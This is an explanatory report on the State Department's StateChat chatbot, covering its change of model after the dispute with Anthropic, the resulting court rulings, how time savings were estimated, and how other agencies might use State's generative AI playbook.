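Federal agencies first got Claude through OneGov, a programme in which the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates favourable software prices for the government. Nextgov/FCW reports that many of those prices were temporary, so agencies already had reason to expect they might need to change models.

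The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* called GPT-4.1 "outdated" and said the switch wasn't exactly an upgrade. The criticism is fair, since OpenAI had released several newer models by then. But GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, only about five months before Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their training data ends 13 months apart, which makes the gap between the models look larger than it was.

The department has not explained why it chose GPT-4.1. The most likely reason is that the model was already approved for the department's secure environment. Staff with custom assistants had to pick from government-approved models, which suggests the platform already offered alternatives to Claude.

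### What did the older training cutoff change?

The training cutoff of StateChat's model, the date of the newest text it had learned from, moved back from June 2025 to May 2024. The year in between included important events for a foreign ministry, such as the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria in December 2024 and Trump's return to the White House the following month.

The model's cutoff does not limit which documents StateChat can look up, because the model can use a new cable if it receives the text along with the question.

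For example, an employee might have asked in March 2026, "Who is the president of Syria?" Ahmed al-Sharaa had become president in January 2025, after one model's cutoff but before the other's.

| What StateChat receives | Likely answer with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Likely answer with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | Ahmed al-Sharaa | Bashar al-Assad |
| The question and a recent cable that names al-Sharaa as president | Ahmed al-Sharaa | Ahmed al-Sharaa |

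Press reports blurred this distinction. Nextgov/FCW said the switch had affected "the data on the internal chatbot", which was now "set back" to May 2024. Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* said that "less data is available to StateChat users, at least temporarily". The only loss of data that either article describes is in what the model learned during training. Neither reports that cables disappeared from the system, though a reader could easily think that two years of them had.

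The connections to cables, internal reports and SharePoint files are part of the department's own system, so changing the model doesn't remove them. The department normally doesn't have to rebuild the document search index either, because separate software usually creates it. Smith reports, for example, that FAMsearch was running inside StateChat in July 2026, months after the switch.

An old training cutoff can still cause mistakes when the model is given a document. Diplomats often write for readers who already know the background, so a 2026 cable about Syria might refer only to "the president". A model whose training data ended before Assad fell could add his name to the summary. The mistake would be hard to spot because the rest of the summary might match the cable.

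At the time of the switch, Claude's training data was about nine months old and GPT-4.1's was about 22 months old. Employees could not rely on either model's training data for current events, but the switch made it more important to attach a recent document and to check the names and titles in the answer.

### Could the department go back to Claude?

Anthropic challenged the government's measures in two courts in March, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The San Francisco case matters more for StateChat because it also covered the president's order to other agencies.

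On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked that order. She wrote that the measures "appear designed to punish Anthropic" and that if the Pentagon was worried about security, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). The injunction barred 17 agencies, including the State Department, from enforcing the order, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend's alert *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding “Supply Chain Risk” Designation*. Lin delayed the injunction for a week to let the government appeal, which it did on 2 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026).

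The two cases have since gone in different directions:

| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The president's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and one supply-chain designation | A second designation, under a law on federal purchasing |
| Main ruling | 27 August 2026: the government acted illegally | 25 September 2026: the designation is lawful, by two votes to one |
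| Court's main reason | The government punished the company for criticising it | The Pentagon had enough grounds to see a security risk |
| Who is mainly affected | Agencies across the government | The Pentagon and contractors working for it |

In the San Francisco case, government lawyers argued that AI models are so large and "opaque" that the Pentagon can't inspect them as it would a piece of hardware. Judge Lin found no real basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Her ruling permanently barred the government from enforcing the measures against Anthropic, CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports.

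The Washington ruling is not final either. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear it. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would.

The State Department has therefore been free to offer Claude again since early April, but the court did not require it to, because agencies can still choose their own suppliers. Other parts of the government did go back to Anthropic. GSA restored Anthropic's technology to its earlier status and said it would offer the company's models in the agency's own chatbot. Federal workers could also log back in to Claude for Government, a separate service run by Anthropic (Swift, 2026, *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction*).

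The State Department does not appear to have announced a similar return. It had some reason to wait, because a successful appeal could have forced it to switch again. Each switch means more work for people with custom assistants.

### Which model does StateChat use now?

As of December 2026, the department has not said publicly which model StateChat uses. GPT-4.1 is the last model it is known to have chosen, and the memo's "for now" suggests the department meant that choice to be temporary. Nextgov/FCW's October 2026 summary of a talk by StateChat's product owner does not name a model.

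The government has since gained access to newer models. In August, OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 models for government work through a version of ChatGPT with federal security approval, as Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*. Anthropic made its Fable 5.1 model available to government customers in September, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026). But the State Department runs its own platform, and a model approved in another product may still need work before StateChat can use it.

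Employees shouldn't rely on the chatbot to tell them which model they are using, because language models often get their own version wrong. The department could solve this by showing the model's name and training cutoff next to the box where staff type their questions. Someone who sees a cutoff of "May 2024" is more likely to attach a recent cable.

### Did the department test the replacement?

The department does not appear to have published any test of StateChat with GPT-4.1 or any comparison with Claude. In the StratML version of the playbook, the State Department recommends testing each major release. Switching models should count as a major release because it can change all of the chatbot's answers.

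A few days is too short for a full round of tests, especially one that involves groups of users. However, the department may have tested GPT-4.1 before approving it for the platform in February, and it may have run more tests after the switch.

The playbook would be a good place to explain the switch, since other agencies could face the same problem, but the press accounts of it by Smith, MeriTalk and Nextgov/FCW don't mention the switch. The StratML version doesn't either, but it ends with beta testing, which took place long before the switch. The department may discuss it in a later chapter.

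### Did the shared platform help?

The playbook recommends a platform that can hold several products, though such a platform may offer only one model. The department's platform held several products and offered several models. It let developers connect their software to more than one model, and it kept the chatbot separate from the model behind it.

This design probably kept the service running. Nobody appears to have reported a long interruption, and the number of users kept growing. If the department had bought a finished chatbot that worked only with Claude, it would have had to find and approve a replacement, and staff might have had no chatbot for months.

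The shared platform also had a disadvantage, because every tool that used Claude had to change at the same time when the department removed the model. The department has not said how many staff-built projects on the platform relied on Claude. An agency that follows the playbook should keep a list of which model each tool uses, so that it knows immediately whom to warn.

The agency should have a second model ready. Approval alone isn't enough, because an approved model can be much older than the one it replaces. The agency could run the same test questions on both models every few months and save the answers. If it lost its main model, it would already know which tasks the second model did badly.

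Even the ability to switch models would not protect an agency from losing the company that runs its platform. Hegseth's original statement barred anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Palantir and Microsoft, whose technology StateChat uses, both work for the military. The courts blocked the ban, but a similar dispute with either company would be much harder for the State Department to handle than a change of model.

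## How much time does StateChat save?

StateChat's users say it saves them roughly one and a half to two hours a week. The State Department does not appear to have published any test that timed the same work with and without the chatbot, so this figure depends on employees' memories and estimates. The main evidence is a 2025 survey, conducted before the department changed the model behind StateChat.

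### What users reported in 2025

The survey ran from 26 August to 26 September 2025. Smith reports that about 3,700 employees started it and 2,706 gave enough answers for the department to analyse. That is 5% to 6% of the people who had used StateChat by then.

Among regular users, 90% said the chatbot saved them time. The department also reported that 96% would recommend it and that the average saving was 1.6 hours per week per task.

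Smith's account doesn't define "regular user" or "per task", and both affect what the results mean. People tend to stop using a tool that wastes their time, so regular users are mostly people the tool already suits. An employee who gave up on StateChat after a bad week would probably not count against the 90%.

"Per task" most likely refers to a type of work, such as drafting emails or summarising cables. If so, someone who saved the average amount on both would save 3.2 hours a week. The average may exclude the regular users who saved nothing, in which case the average for all regular users would be about 1.4 hours.

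The regular users who said they saved no time blamed the quality of the answers, the time they spent checking them, and weak links between StateChat and the systems they already used. A better model could improve the answers, and engineers could improve the links. Checking will be harder to reduce, because department policy requires it.

GSA employees have similar complaints about their agency's own chatbot. In a 2025 GSA survey, 52% of respondents named its lack of integration with their existing work as a drawback. A third said inaccurate content kept them from using it more, and a third said the same of poor output.

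### Why the department rules out statistical inference

Statistical inference means using a sample to estimate something about a larger group. It works best when researchers pick people at random, because a random sample is unlikely to differ much from the whole group. If the department had picked 2,706 regular users at random and 90% had reported saving time, the share among all regular users would very probably have been between 89% and 91%.

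The department instead let employees choose whether to take part. Keen users have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about StateChat than people who tried it once. More responses would not solve this, since they could also come from keen users. The department therefore said that statistical inference was not appropriate, and its 90% figure describes only the people who answered.

GSA could measure this problem because it had both a voluntary survey and usage logs. The survey's 281 respondents used the chatbot much more than the average employee.

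| How often people used GSA's chatbot | Share of all staff, from logs | Share of survey respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Never | About 65% | 26% |
| Tried it at least once | 24% | 38% |
| Weekly | 9% | 22% |
| At least daily | 2% | 14% |

This can distort an average. If, hypothetically, daily users saved four hours a week, weekly users saved one hour, and people who had only tried the chatbot saved nothing, the survey average would be about an hour per user, while the true average would be about half an hour.

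GSA's logs covered only the first five weeks after its launch, while the State Department ran its survey after a year of department-wide use of StateChat, so the distortion in the State Department's survey could be smaller or larger. The department could find out by comparing respondents' use of StateChat with everyone else's, and could then give less weight to heavy users' answers. This would correct for how often people use the tool, but not for how much they like it.

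### Do the fund's totals add up?

The Technology Modernization Fund says that users save an average of two hours a week, that StateChat saves 20,000 hours a week "across top use cases", and that it will save nearly 2 million hours in 2026. The fund doesn't explain how it reached these figures, which imply very different annual totals.

| Starting point | Calculation | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
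| The saving on top uses | 20,000 hours × 52 weeks | 1.04 million |
| The projection for 2026 | Not published | Nearly 2 million |
| The average saving, applied to every user | 62,000 people × 2 hours × 52 weeks | About 6.4 million |

The fund does not claim 6.4 million hours, but a reader who multiplied its average by its user total would get that number. Three assumptions could help to reconcile the figures:

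- **Only some users save two hours.** The projection works out to about 38,000 hours a week, which is what 19,000 people would save at two hours each. That is 31% of the 62,000 users, a believable share if the total counts everyone who has ever used the chatbot.
- **The top uses account for about half the saving.** Other tasks would then have to supply the remaining 18,000 or so hours a week.
- **The saving grows during the year.** If it started 2026 at 20,000 hours a week and rose steadily, it would have to reach about 57,000 by December to produce 2 million hours. The number of users grew by less than 40% between September 2025 and June 2026, so growth in users could explain only part of this.

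The first assumption probably explains most of the gap between the projection and 6.4 million. It may also explain the 20,000 hours. StateChat had roughly 10,000 weekly users in spring 2025, and saving two hours each would give that total, though the match may be a coincidence.

The two-hour average probably comes from the department's survey, since the fund also repeats the survey's 96% recommendation rate. The fund may have rounded up 1.6 hours and dropped "per task", or added together the savings on several tasks. Either way, a total for all users assumes that people who didn't answer the survey save time at a similar rate. The department said its survey couldn't support that kind of conclusion.

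Readers can't check the totals unless the fund publishes how many people it counted, how many weeks it assumed they worked, and whether it included users who saved nothing. Accounting for annual leave alone would lower the first total in the table, since 20,000 hours a week over 46 working weeks comes to 920,000 hours a year.

### What does the $94 million represent?

The fund values the projected saving of 2 million hours at $94 million, or $47 an hour. That is about $98,000 for a full-time year of 2,080 hours, a reasonable average salary. The State Department apparently used a higher rate in its earlier lease project, about $78 an hour. At that rate, the projected saving would be worth $157 million.

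Neither amount is money the department can spend on something else. If StateChat saves a salaried diplomat two hours, the department still pays the same salary. Its spending falls only if it then cuts overtime, contractors or staff, and it has not published evidence that StateChat led to any of these cuts.

Congress's auditors, the GAO, count only reductions in actual spending as cost savings. *Technology Modernization Fund* (GAO, 2026) reports that, by that measure, 11 projects supported by the fund had saved a total of $13.5 million by June 2025, and StateChat was not among them. The fund's estimate of StateChat's savings in a single year is seven times that total, which shows how much the result depends on what counts as a saving.

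GSA's administrator objected that GAO's approach understates the fund's benefits because it leaves out money that agencies avoided spending. The administrator added that cost savings can be hard to capture, and described saved time as one of several "ancillary" benefits that agencies report. GAO agreed the total would be higher if it included avoided costs, but said the law requires it to report cost savings. The administrator has a point, since an extra hour for meeting foreign officials is valuable even if no budget shrinks. But the $94 million is better understood as an estimate of the value of the saved time than as a return to taxpayers.

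Even if StateChat saves far less time than the fund expects, the time saved in a year could be worth more than the fund's $18.2 million investment. At $47 an hour, that investment equals about 387,000 hours, a fifth of the saving projected for 2026. This calculation leaves out the department's other spending on StateChat and assumes that employees use the saved time well.

### What self-reported savings miss

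To report a saving, employees have to guess how long a task would have taken without StateChat. They may guess too high if they remember how tedious it was to summarise cables by hand. They may also forget to count the time they spent rewording prompts or getting answers they discarded.

The UK's Department for Business and Trade tried to correct for some of these errors when it tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, in late 2024. It gave about 30% of its 1,000 licences to randomly chosen staff and the rest to volunteers. For a week, participants recorded each use of Copilot, including how long the task took and how long they thought it would have taken without it.

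The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) adjusts these estimates by counting the time spent on a task as a loss if the employee didn't use Copilot's output or did the task only because Copilot was available. For example, a task that took half an hour instead of an estimated two hours would normally count as a saving of an hour and a half, but it counted as a loss of half an hour if the employee didn't use the result.

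These corrections greatly reduced the estimated savings for some tasks. The average saving fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3 for drafting documents, but from 1.7 hours to 0.4 for editing them and from 0.8 hours to none for presentations. Making images went from saving 1.5 hours to losing half an hour, mainly because staff made images they didn't use or wouldn't otherwise have made.

The second correction may be too strict, because a summary of a meeting that nobody would otherwise have written up could still help a colleague who missed it. But producing the summary took time, which a survey covering only time saved would not count. StateChat could easily create extra work in the same way, for instance if staff write longer reports because drafting is easier and their colleagues then have to read them.

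The British evaluators also watched six people do short tasks with Copilot and five colleagues do them without it. Another analyst scored the results for accuracy and quality without knowing who had used Copilot. The table gives the average time in minutes and seconds, and the average accuracy score out of five.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
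|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Copilot users finished their slides almost eight minutes sooner, but the slides were much less accurate, so someone would have needed to spend time correcting them. The Excel result contradicts the diaries, in which staff reported that Copilot saved them time on data analysis.

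Each average comes from only a few people, so one unusually slow or skilled person could have changed it a lot. AI models have also improved so much since 2024 that the poor results for slides and spreadsheets are probably out of date. The strong result for summaries is encouraging for StateChat, since summarising cables is one of its main uses. But a summary of thirty cables is harder to get right than a short exercise.

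The time staff spend checking Copilot's work also varies by task. Staff said they spent less time checking emails with Copilot in 51% of cases, but more time checking presentations in 30%. Among the people who returned diaries, 22% remembered Copilot presenting false or misleading information as fact. Others may have missed such errors, and an employee who doesn't notice a mistake will report larger time savings than one who stops to fix it.

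The British department found no robust evidence that saved time had raised productivity, though it collected little data on the question. Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement in the work of those who had it. Some participants said they used the time for more strategic work, while others attended training or took a lunchtime walk. Evidence of time savings is therefore not enough to support the Technology Modernization Fund's claim that State Department staff now spend more time on analysis and relationships.

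Staff who received a Copilot licence at random were about as satisfied as those who had volunteered, which is some evidence in favour of voluntary surveys. However, the randomly chosen staff held about 30% of the licences and returned only 18% of the diaries, so the least interested may not have replied.

### How do other governments' figures compare?

Other estimates are close to StateChat's. *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains* (Werner, 2025) covers a British trial with 20,000 civil servants. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports on a longer trial at Britain's welfare department, the Department for Work and Pensions. The newest figure comes from the first survey by Japan's Digital Agency on its AI service Gen-nai, reported in AiSeek's *71.7% of Gen-nai respondents satisfied* (2026). The Foreign Service Journal cites a study of AI users by the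 Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The last column converts each figure to a five-day, 40-hour week.

| Group | Published saving | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| StateChat users, 2025 survey | 1.6 hours a week per task | At least 1.6 |
| StateChat users, according to the fund | 2 hours a week | 2 |
| British civil servants, 2024 | 26 minutes a day | About 2.2 |
| Department for Work and Pensions staff, 2024–25 | 19 minutes a day | About 1.6 |
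| Japanese government users, 2026 | 1.83 hours a week | 1.8 |
| AI users in the St. Louis study | 5.4% of working time | About 2.2 |

The agreement between different governments' figures makes two hours a week more believable for people who use these tools often. Office workers in different governments do similar things with chatbots, so similar savings would make sense. But most of these figures depend at least partly on users' own estimates, and people in London and Tokyo could overestimate for the same reasons as people in Washington.

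Pennsylvania trained 175 employees to use ChatGPT and reported an average saving of 95 minutes when they used it to draft and summarise long documents, according to McCue (2026), in *NJSPL Co-Principal Investigator Gregory Porumbescu Co-Authors Report on Government Officials’ AI Use*. This figure is harder to compare because McCue doesn't specify whether it means 95 minutes a day, a week or a document. A saving of 95 minutes every workday would add up to nearly eight hours a week.

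None of these averages applies to everyone with access. In the Japanese survey, 31.2% of respondents said they rarely or never used Gen-nai. At the Department for Business and Trade, an average of 64% of licence holders used Copilot in a given week. An estimate for a whole workforce has to include the people who save no time because they don't use the tool.

### How could the department measure it properly?

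Nextgov/FCW reports that the playbook advises agencies to measure impact through surveys and focus groups. These are good ways to learn why people like or dislike a tool, but to find out how much time it saves, the department would need to compare similar people doing the same work with and without it.

Most State Department staff have already used StateChat, so it is too late to hold the chatbot back from a random group. The department could still do this with its planned AI agents or another major new function. A good study might work like this:

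1. **Publish the plan first.** The department would choose the tasks, the measures and the method of analysis before it saw any results, so that nobody could later pick only the flattering ones.
2. **Stagger access at random.** A third of embassies and offices might get the new function immediately, a third after three months and the rest after six. Whole offices should get it together, because colleagues share tips and documents.
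3. **Time realistic tasks.** Staff with and without the function would do the same work, such as drafting a cable from rough notes. The clock would stop only when they had checked the result and were ready to send it.
4. **Grade the work blind.** Experienced officers would count errors and score quality without knowing how each person had done the task.
5. **Follow ordinary work as well.** The department would compare overtime, backlogs and the time taken to finish routine cases across all the offices, to see whether faster tasks led to more finished work or shorter hours.
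6. **Count everyone.** The results for offices with access should include people who never used the new function. Otherwise the study would again measure only its keenest users.

The timed part doesn't need to be large. Suppose a task takes about 40 minutes, with a standard deviation of 15 minutes between people. A test with about 140 people in each group, or 280 in total, would have an 80% chance of detecting an average saving of five minutes. That total is roughly a tenth of the number who completed the 2025 survey. At the fund's rate of $47 an hour, two hours from each participant would cost about $26,000 in staff time, plus the graders.

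StateChat's effect on ordinary work would be harder to measure. Overtime and backlogs also depend on crises, visits by senior officials and staff shortages, so the department would need several months of data from many offices to isolate the software's effect.

For StateChat, the department could give existing users the timed tasks and randomly assign each person to work with or without the chatbot. This would be quick, but it could overstate the benefit because people who have relied on StateChat for two years may have become slower without it. The department could reduce this problem by also testing new employees who haven't used the chatbot.

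## Can other agencies follow the playbook?

Most agencies could use the State Department's advice on testing, security and staff support, but few have a good reason to repeat the whole project. Federal rules already require some of its steps, and an agency can now buy a chatbot that does much of what StateChat does.

### How does it compare with Homeland Security's playbook?

The Department of Homeland Security published its own generative AI playbook on 7 January 2025, 13 days before the change of administration. The playbook is for state and local officials as well as federal ones, and it draws on three pilots (DHS, 2025). One pilot helped investigators find leads, another helped local governments plan for hazards, and the third trained immigration officers.

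Homeland Security arranged its advice by subject, so an agency can start with whichever subject it needs, while State arranged its playbook as a sequence. The law firm Alston & Bird summarises the Homeland Security advice in detail, and Biometric Update's *DHS unveils ‘playbook’ for deployment of AI by the public sector* focuses on privacy and civil rights.

| | Homeland Security, 2025 | State, 2026 |
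|---|---|---|
| Readers | State, local and federal officials | Federal agencies |
| Structure | Seven subjects | Seven stages, with durations |
| Evidence | Three pilots | One chatbot, from first tests to 62,000 users |
| Civil rights | Civil liberties experts on the pilot teams | A general commitment, with privacy and accessibility reviews |
| Testing | Regular trials with users, and tests of resistance to attack | Three layers of tests for each major release, and a separate evaluation team |
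| Measurement | Criteria for success set before a pilot starts | Usage data during beta, then surveys and focus groups |

Homeland Security's advice is stronger on civil rights than State's. Homeland Security advises agencies not to base a critical decision on AI output alone, and to work with civil rights experts throughout development. The StratML version of State's playbook lists protecting civil rights among its values, but the partner offices it names deal with security, privacy, records and accessibility, and none covers civil rights in general.

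The difference partly reflects the work, since a mistake in an immigration case can lead to someone losing the right to stay in the country, while a badly drafted email rarely does much harm. But State's plan to use StateChat in choosing promotion boards shows that an office chatbot can easily become part of decisions about people.

State's playbook is more useful than Homeland Security's to an agency that has finished a pilot and wants to reach its whole workforce, because its account of security approval and training comes from a service that tens of thousands of people have used. An agency could sensibly follow Homeland Security on success criteria and civil rights reviews, and State on testing and rollout.

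The older playbook no longer reliably reflects Homeland Security's own policy. President Trump revoked the executive order it was written to follow, and a new departmental directive took effect in September 2026. The directive lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including bans on particular uses, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that a rule with a built-in waiver is not a rule.

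### What must agencies do anyway?

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda on 3 April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. Agencies have to follow both, whether or not they take State's advice.

Under M-25-21, agencies must name a chief AI officer and publish a list of their AI uses at least once a year. They also had 270 days to write a policy on generative AI, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation*. The 24 major departments and agencies had to publish an AI strategy within 180 days, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

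The State Department released its combined data and AI strategy on 30 September 2025, 180 days after the memorandum. The Department of Energy approved its generative AI policy on 29 December, 270 days after it. So some of what the playbook presents as good groundwork was probably also a response to a deadline.

M-25-21 also requires agencies to share with the rest of the government the custom AI code they are using, with limited exceptions, according to the National Law Review. An agency that wants to copy StateChat should therefore ask for the code as well as the playbook. It might not get all the code, since StateChat relies on commercial software.

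The purchasing memorandum, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), applies to purchases that agencies opened to bids from about October 2025, and to later renewals of older contracts. It exempts ordinary products with some AI inside, such as a word processor that corrects grammar, but a chatbot's main purpose is AI. Its main requirements for a chatbot are:

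- **Before buying:** bring together officials from purchasing, security, privacy and other relevant offices, consider how staff might use the system, and test the product as far as practicable.
- **In the contract:** forbid the supplier to train commercial AI on the agency's non-public prompts or results without explicit consent. Include terms that make it affordable to change suppliers.
- **Before deployment:** obtain an authority to operate.
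- **During use:** monitor the system regularly. When an agency runs an independent evaluation, it must choose the test data itself, and the supplier should not have access to that data.

The last requirement matters because a supplier that knows the test questions can tune its product to answer them.

### Which uses are "high-impact"?

OMB sets stricter rules for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is the primary basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect. Examples include decisions about someone's rights, privacy, job or access to public services, and decisions about safety, critical infrastructure, or sensitive and classified information.

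Whether a use of StateChat is high-impact depends on what its output is used to decide. The sensitive information StateChat holds does not by itself make every use high-impact. The following classifications are interpretations of the definition, not official rulings.

| Use | High-impact? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a cable for an officer | Probably not | The officer still decides what to do |
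| Ranking employees for promotion | Yes, if managers mainly follow the ranking | It affects their employment |
| Choosing which classified cables to release | Probably, if reviewers usually accept the choice | It affects protected information |
| Assessing a patient's medical risk | Presumed so | OMB names this use |

The medical example comes from Winston & Strawn's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. Before using AI in this way, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. According to the National Law Review, the agency must also train staff to oversee the system, give affected people a remedy or a way to appeal, and pause or stop any use that does not meet the requirements.

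These rules have applied at the Energy Department since 2 April 2026. The department's chief AI officer must approve each high-impact use, even if the tool is already approved for something else. This requirement is useful for any general chatbot because employees can quickly find new uses for it.

The boundary is still unsettled. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the stricter category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). That may be right when a manager reads every application. But if the manager reads only the 20 that the software ranks highest out of 500, the software has in practice rejected the other 480.

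Agencies can waive OMB's minimum precautions, but they must publish the waivers and the reasons for them. Homeland Security's directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so the department should still have to publish this information when it waives an OMB precaution. It may not have to when it waives one of its own additional bans, and Bowman's criticism is strongest in those cases.

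M-25-21 appears to have remained in force in late 2026, because Homeland Security's new directive follows its rules on sharing code. The Federation of American Scientists describes the memorandum as more flexible than the Biden administration's version and says it leaves more decisions to each agency. That helps an agency with experienced staff, but a small agency may have nobody who knows how to write an impact assessment.

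### Where does the playbook help with compliance?

The playbook is most useful for duties that involve security and cooperation between offices. The gaps below are in the first three stages, as set out in the StratML version, and later chapters may cover some of them.

| Duty | Help in the playbook |
|---|---|
| Bring the right officials together | Detailed advice on which offices to involve and when |
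| Obtain an authority to operate | An account of State's own year-long approval |
| Test the system | A three-layer method, but nothing on keeping test data from suppliers |
| Decide whether a use is high-impact | No method |
| Offer affected people an appeal | No procedure |
| Make it possible to change suppliers | Advice to write broad contracts, but not on how to end one |

The most serious gap is the lack of a method for high-impact uses. The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and suppliers struggle to tell when during a purchase they should assess risks. OMB asks agencies to make a first judgement while they are still working out what they need. An agency that follows State's stages should make that judgement during groundwork and repeat it whenever staff propose a new use.

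State's purchasing is also an awkward model for agencies that want to avoid depending on one company. Its 2025 justification for buying only from Palantir may have been lawful, but an agency that copied it would have fewer offers to compare.

### Should an agency build a chatbot or buy one?

State built its own application around a company's language model, and the Energy Department's Joulix platform is broadly similar. Energy already had Joulix when State published its playbook, so agencies can evidently arrive at this design without the playbook.

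The Pentagon has taken a quicker route to at least one of its tools. On 31 August 2026 it added an OpenAI product to its list of AI tools for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*), though security testing took months. An agency that buys a finished product avoids most of the programming but still has to check that the product is safe to use with its own information.

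A third choice is USAi, GSA's shared chatbot service.

| | Build, like State | Buy a finished product | Use GSA's shared service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over data | Greatest, with direct links to internal systems | Depends on the contract and the product's security approval | Limited by GSA's design and its moderate security level |
| Cost | High at the start, then staff and model costs | Mainly licences, which continue every year | Little development, but the agency must confirm any charges |
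| Speed | A year or more | Months, if testing goes well | Potentially fastest, after local privacy and security checks |
| Dependence | On the platform's supplier, though models can change | Often on one company for both model and application | On GSA and the models it offers |

Building a custom chatbot makes the most sense when it needs to search sensitive internal records that no available product can safely reach. StateChat's links to cables are a good example. If staff mainly want help with emails and meeting notes, a custom system is hard to justify.

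The State Department itself does both. Besides StateChat, it uses StateInsight, a tool built by Palantir that combines financial and performance data, according to Government Transformation's *Case Study*. The Foreign Service Journal's *Leading from the Edge* (2026) notes that some staff also have Google's Gemini and that the hackathon teams needed no developers. The teams' work shows how much an agency can try before paying for its own platform, but most of their tools were for training, so it doesn't show that Gemini could replace a system connected to diplomatic cables.

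An agency can also build a chatbot with a narrow purpose. FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management launched a test version of a chatbot in October 2026 to answer questions about federal workforce data. The data was already public, which removes much of the risk of a leak, but the answers still have to be accurate.

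For most agencies in late 2026, buying a generative AI tool is a better default than building one. They have more approved products to choose from than State had in 2024, and a tool that takes two years to build could be outdated by the time it launches. To avoid depending on one supplier, an agency can keep a second product approved and store its prompts and documents outside both.

### Is State's experience a good guide?

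The best argument for copying State is that its team has already made many of the early mistakes. The playbook includes sample documents as well as advice, so another agency doesn't have to write its own forms and plans from scratch. StateChat has also stayed in service through a change of model and a large reorganisation, which is a harder test than a pilot.

But State started with its own data office, years of preparation and $18.2 million from a special fund. It also wrote the account of its own success, and departments have little reason to report money they wasted. No other agency's results are available for comparison, so it is unclear which steps were necessary.

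No agency appears to have announced that it has followed the playbook. This is unsurprising after five months, since the advised groundwork alone takes at least two years. The Technology Modernization Fund nevertheless says the guidance extends the value of its investment "to the entire federal government". That claim will be fair once other agencies report that the playbook saved them time or money.

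Public reaction to the playbook so far seems to have been mainly news summaries, with little detailed criticism. The Foreign Service Journal came closest to challenging it, arguing before the playbook came out that useful AI tools don't need to be "custom builds with seven-figure price tags". For everyday office work, that argument is stronger than any the playbook makes for building custom tools.

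### What could an agency of 2,000 people do?

Imagine an agency with 2,000 employees that is not one of the 24 major agencies. It handles personal information and draft decisions, has a small IT department, and wants help with summaries, letters and questions about its own rules.

State's $18.2 million would come to $9,100 for each of these employees, compared with about $230 at State. Even a system a tenth as expensive would cost $910 per employee. A small agency needs many of the same security controls and specialists as a large one, so the cost does not fall in proportion to the number of employees.

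Suppose instead that a licence for a finished product cost $240 a year, or $480,000 for everyone. Each employee would need to save just over five hours a year to cover the price, at the Technology Modernization Fund's rate of $47 an hour and before counting training and administration. The agency could lower the bill by buying licences only for people who use them.

It could adapt State's seven stages like this. The durations are rough estimates for an agency that buys.

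| State's stage | What the small agency should do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Groundwork | Shorten: write the required policy, pick a few tasks, check the security level and identify any high-impact uses | 3 to 6 months |
| Alpha | Shorten: have 20 to 30 people try two approved products | 1 to 2 months |
| Beta | Keep: try the better product with 200 ordinary staff | 3 to 4 months |
| Launch | Shorten: open it one office at a time | 2 to 4 weeks |
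| Adoption | Keep: train people with examples from their own jobs | 6 to 8 months |
| Deeper functions | Skip at first, including agents and a custom platform | None |
| Impact assessment | Start during beta and repeat after a change of model | Ongoing |

On this plan the agency would be ready to launch after 7 to 12 months, compared with 32 to 48 under State's advice, mostly because it would do less groundwork. It can find out whether a chatbot can summarise its reports without a data office or a dozen six-month campaigns. It still needs to tidy up its rules and guidance before connecting them to the chatbot, because a chatbot that finds two versions of a leave policy may quote the wrong one.

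In alpha, the agency needs enough testers to cover security, privacy, records and accessibility, as well as several people who do the ordinary work. Scaling down State's numbers would provide too few, because its 150 testers were about 0.2% of its workforce and the same share here would be four people. The testers should use the agency's own documents, including bad scans and long tables, because suppliers usually leave these out of their demonstrations.

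The beta is the agency's best chance to get better evidence than State has. The agency could choose 200 employees at random, give half of them the chatbot first, and time both groups on the same tasks. For a 40-minute task like the one in the earlier example, groups of 100 would usually be enough to detect a six-minute difference. The agency should also record errors, because writing a letter faster is no improvement if the letter gives the wrong deadline.

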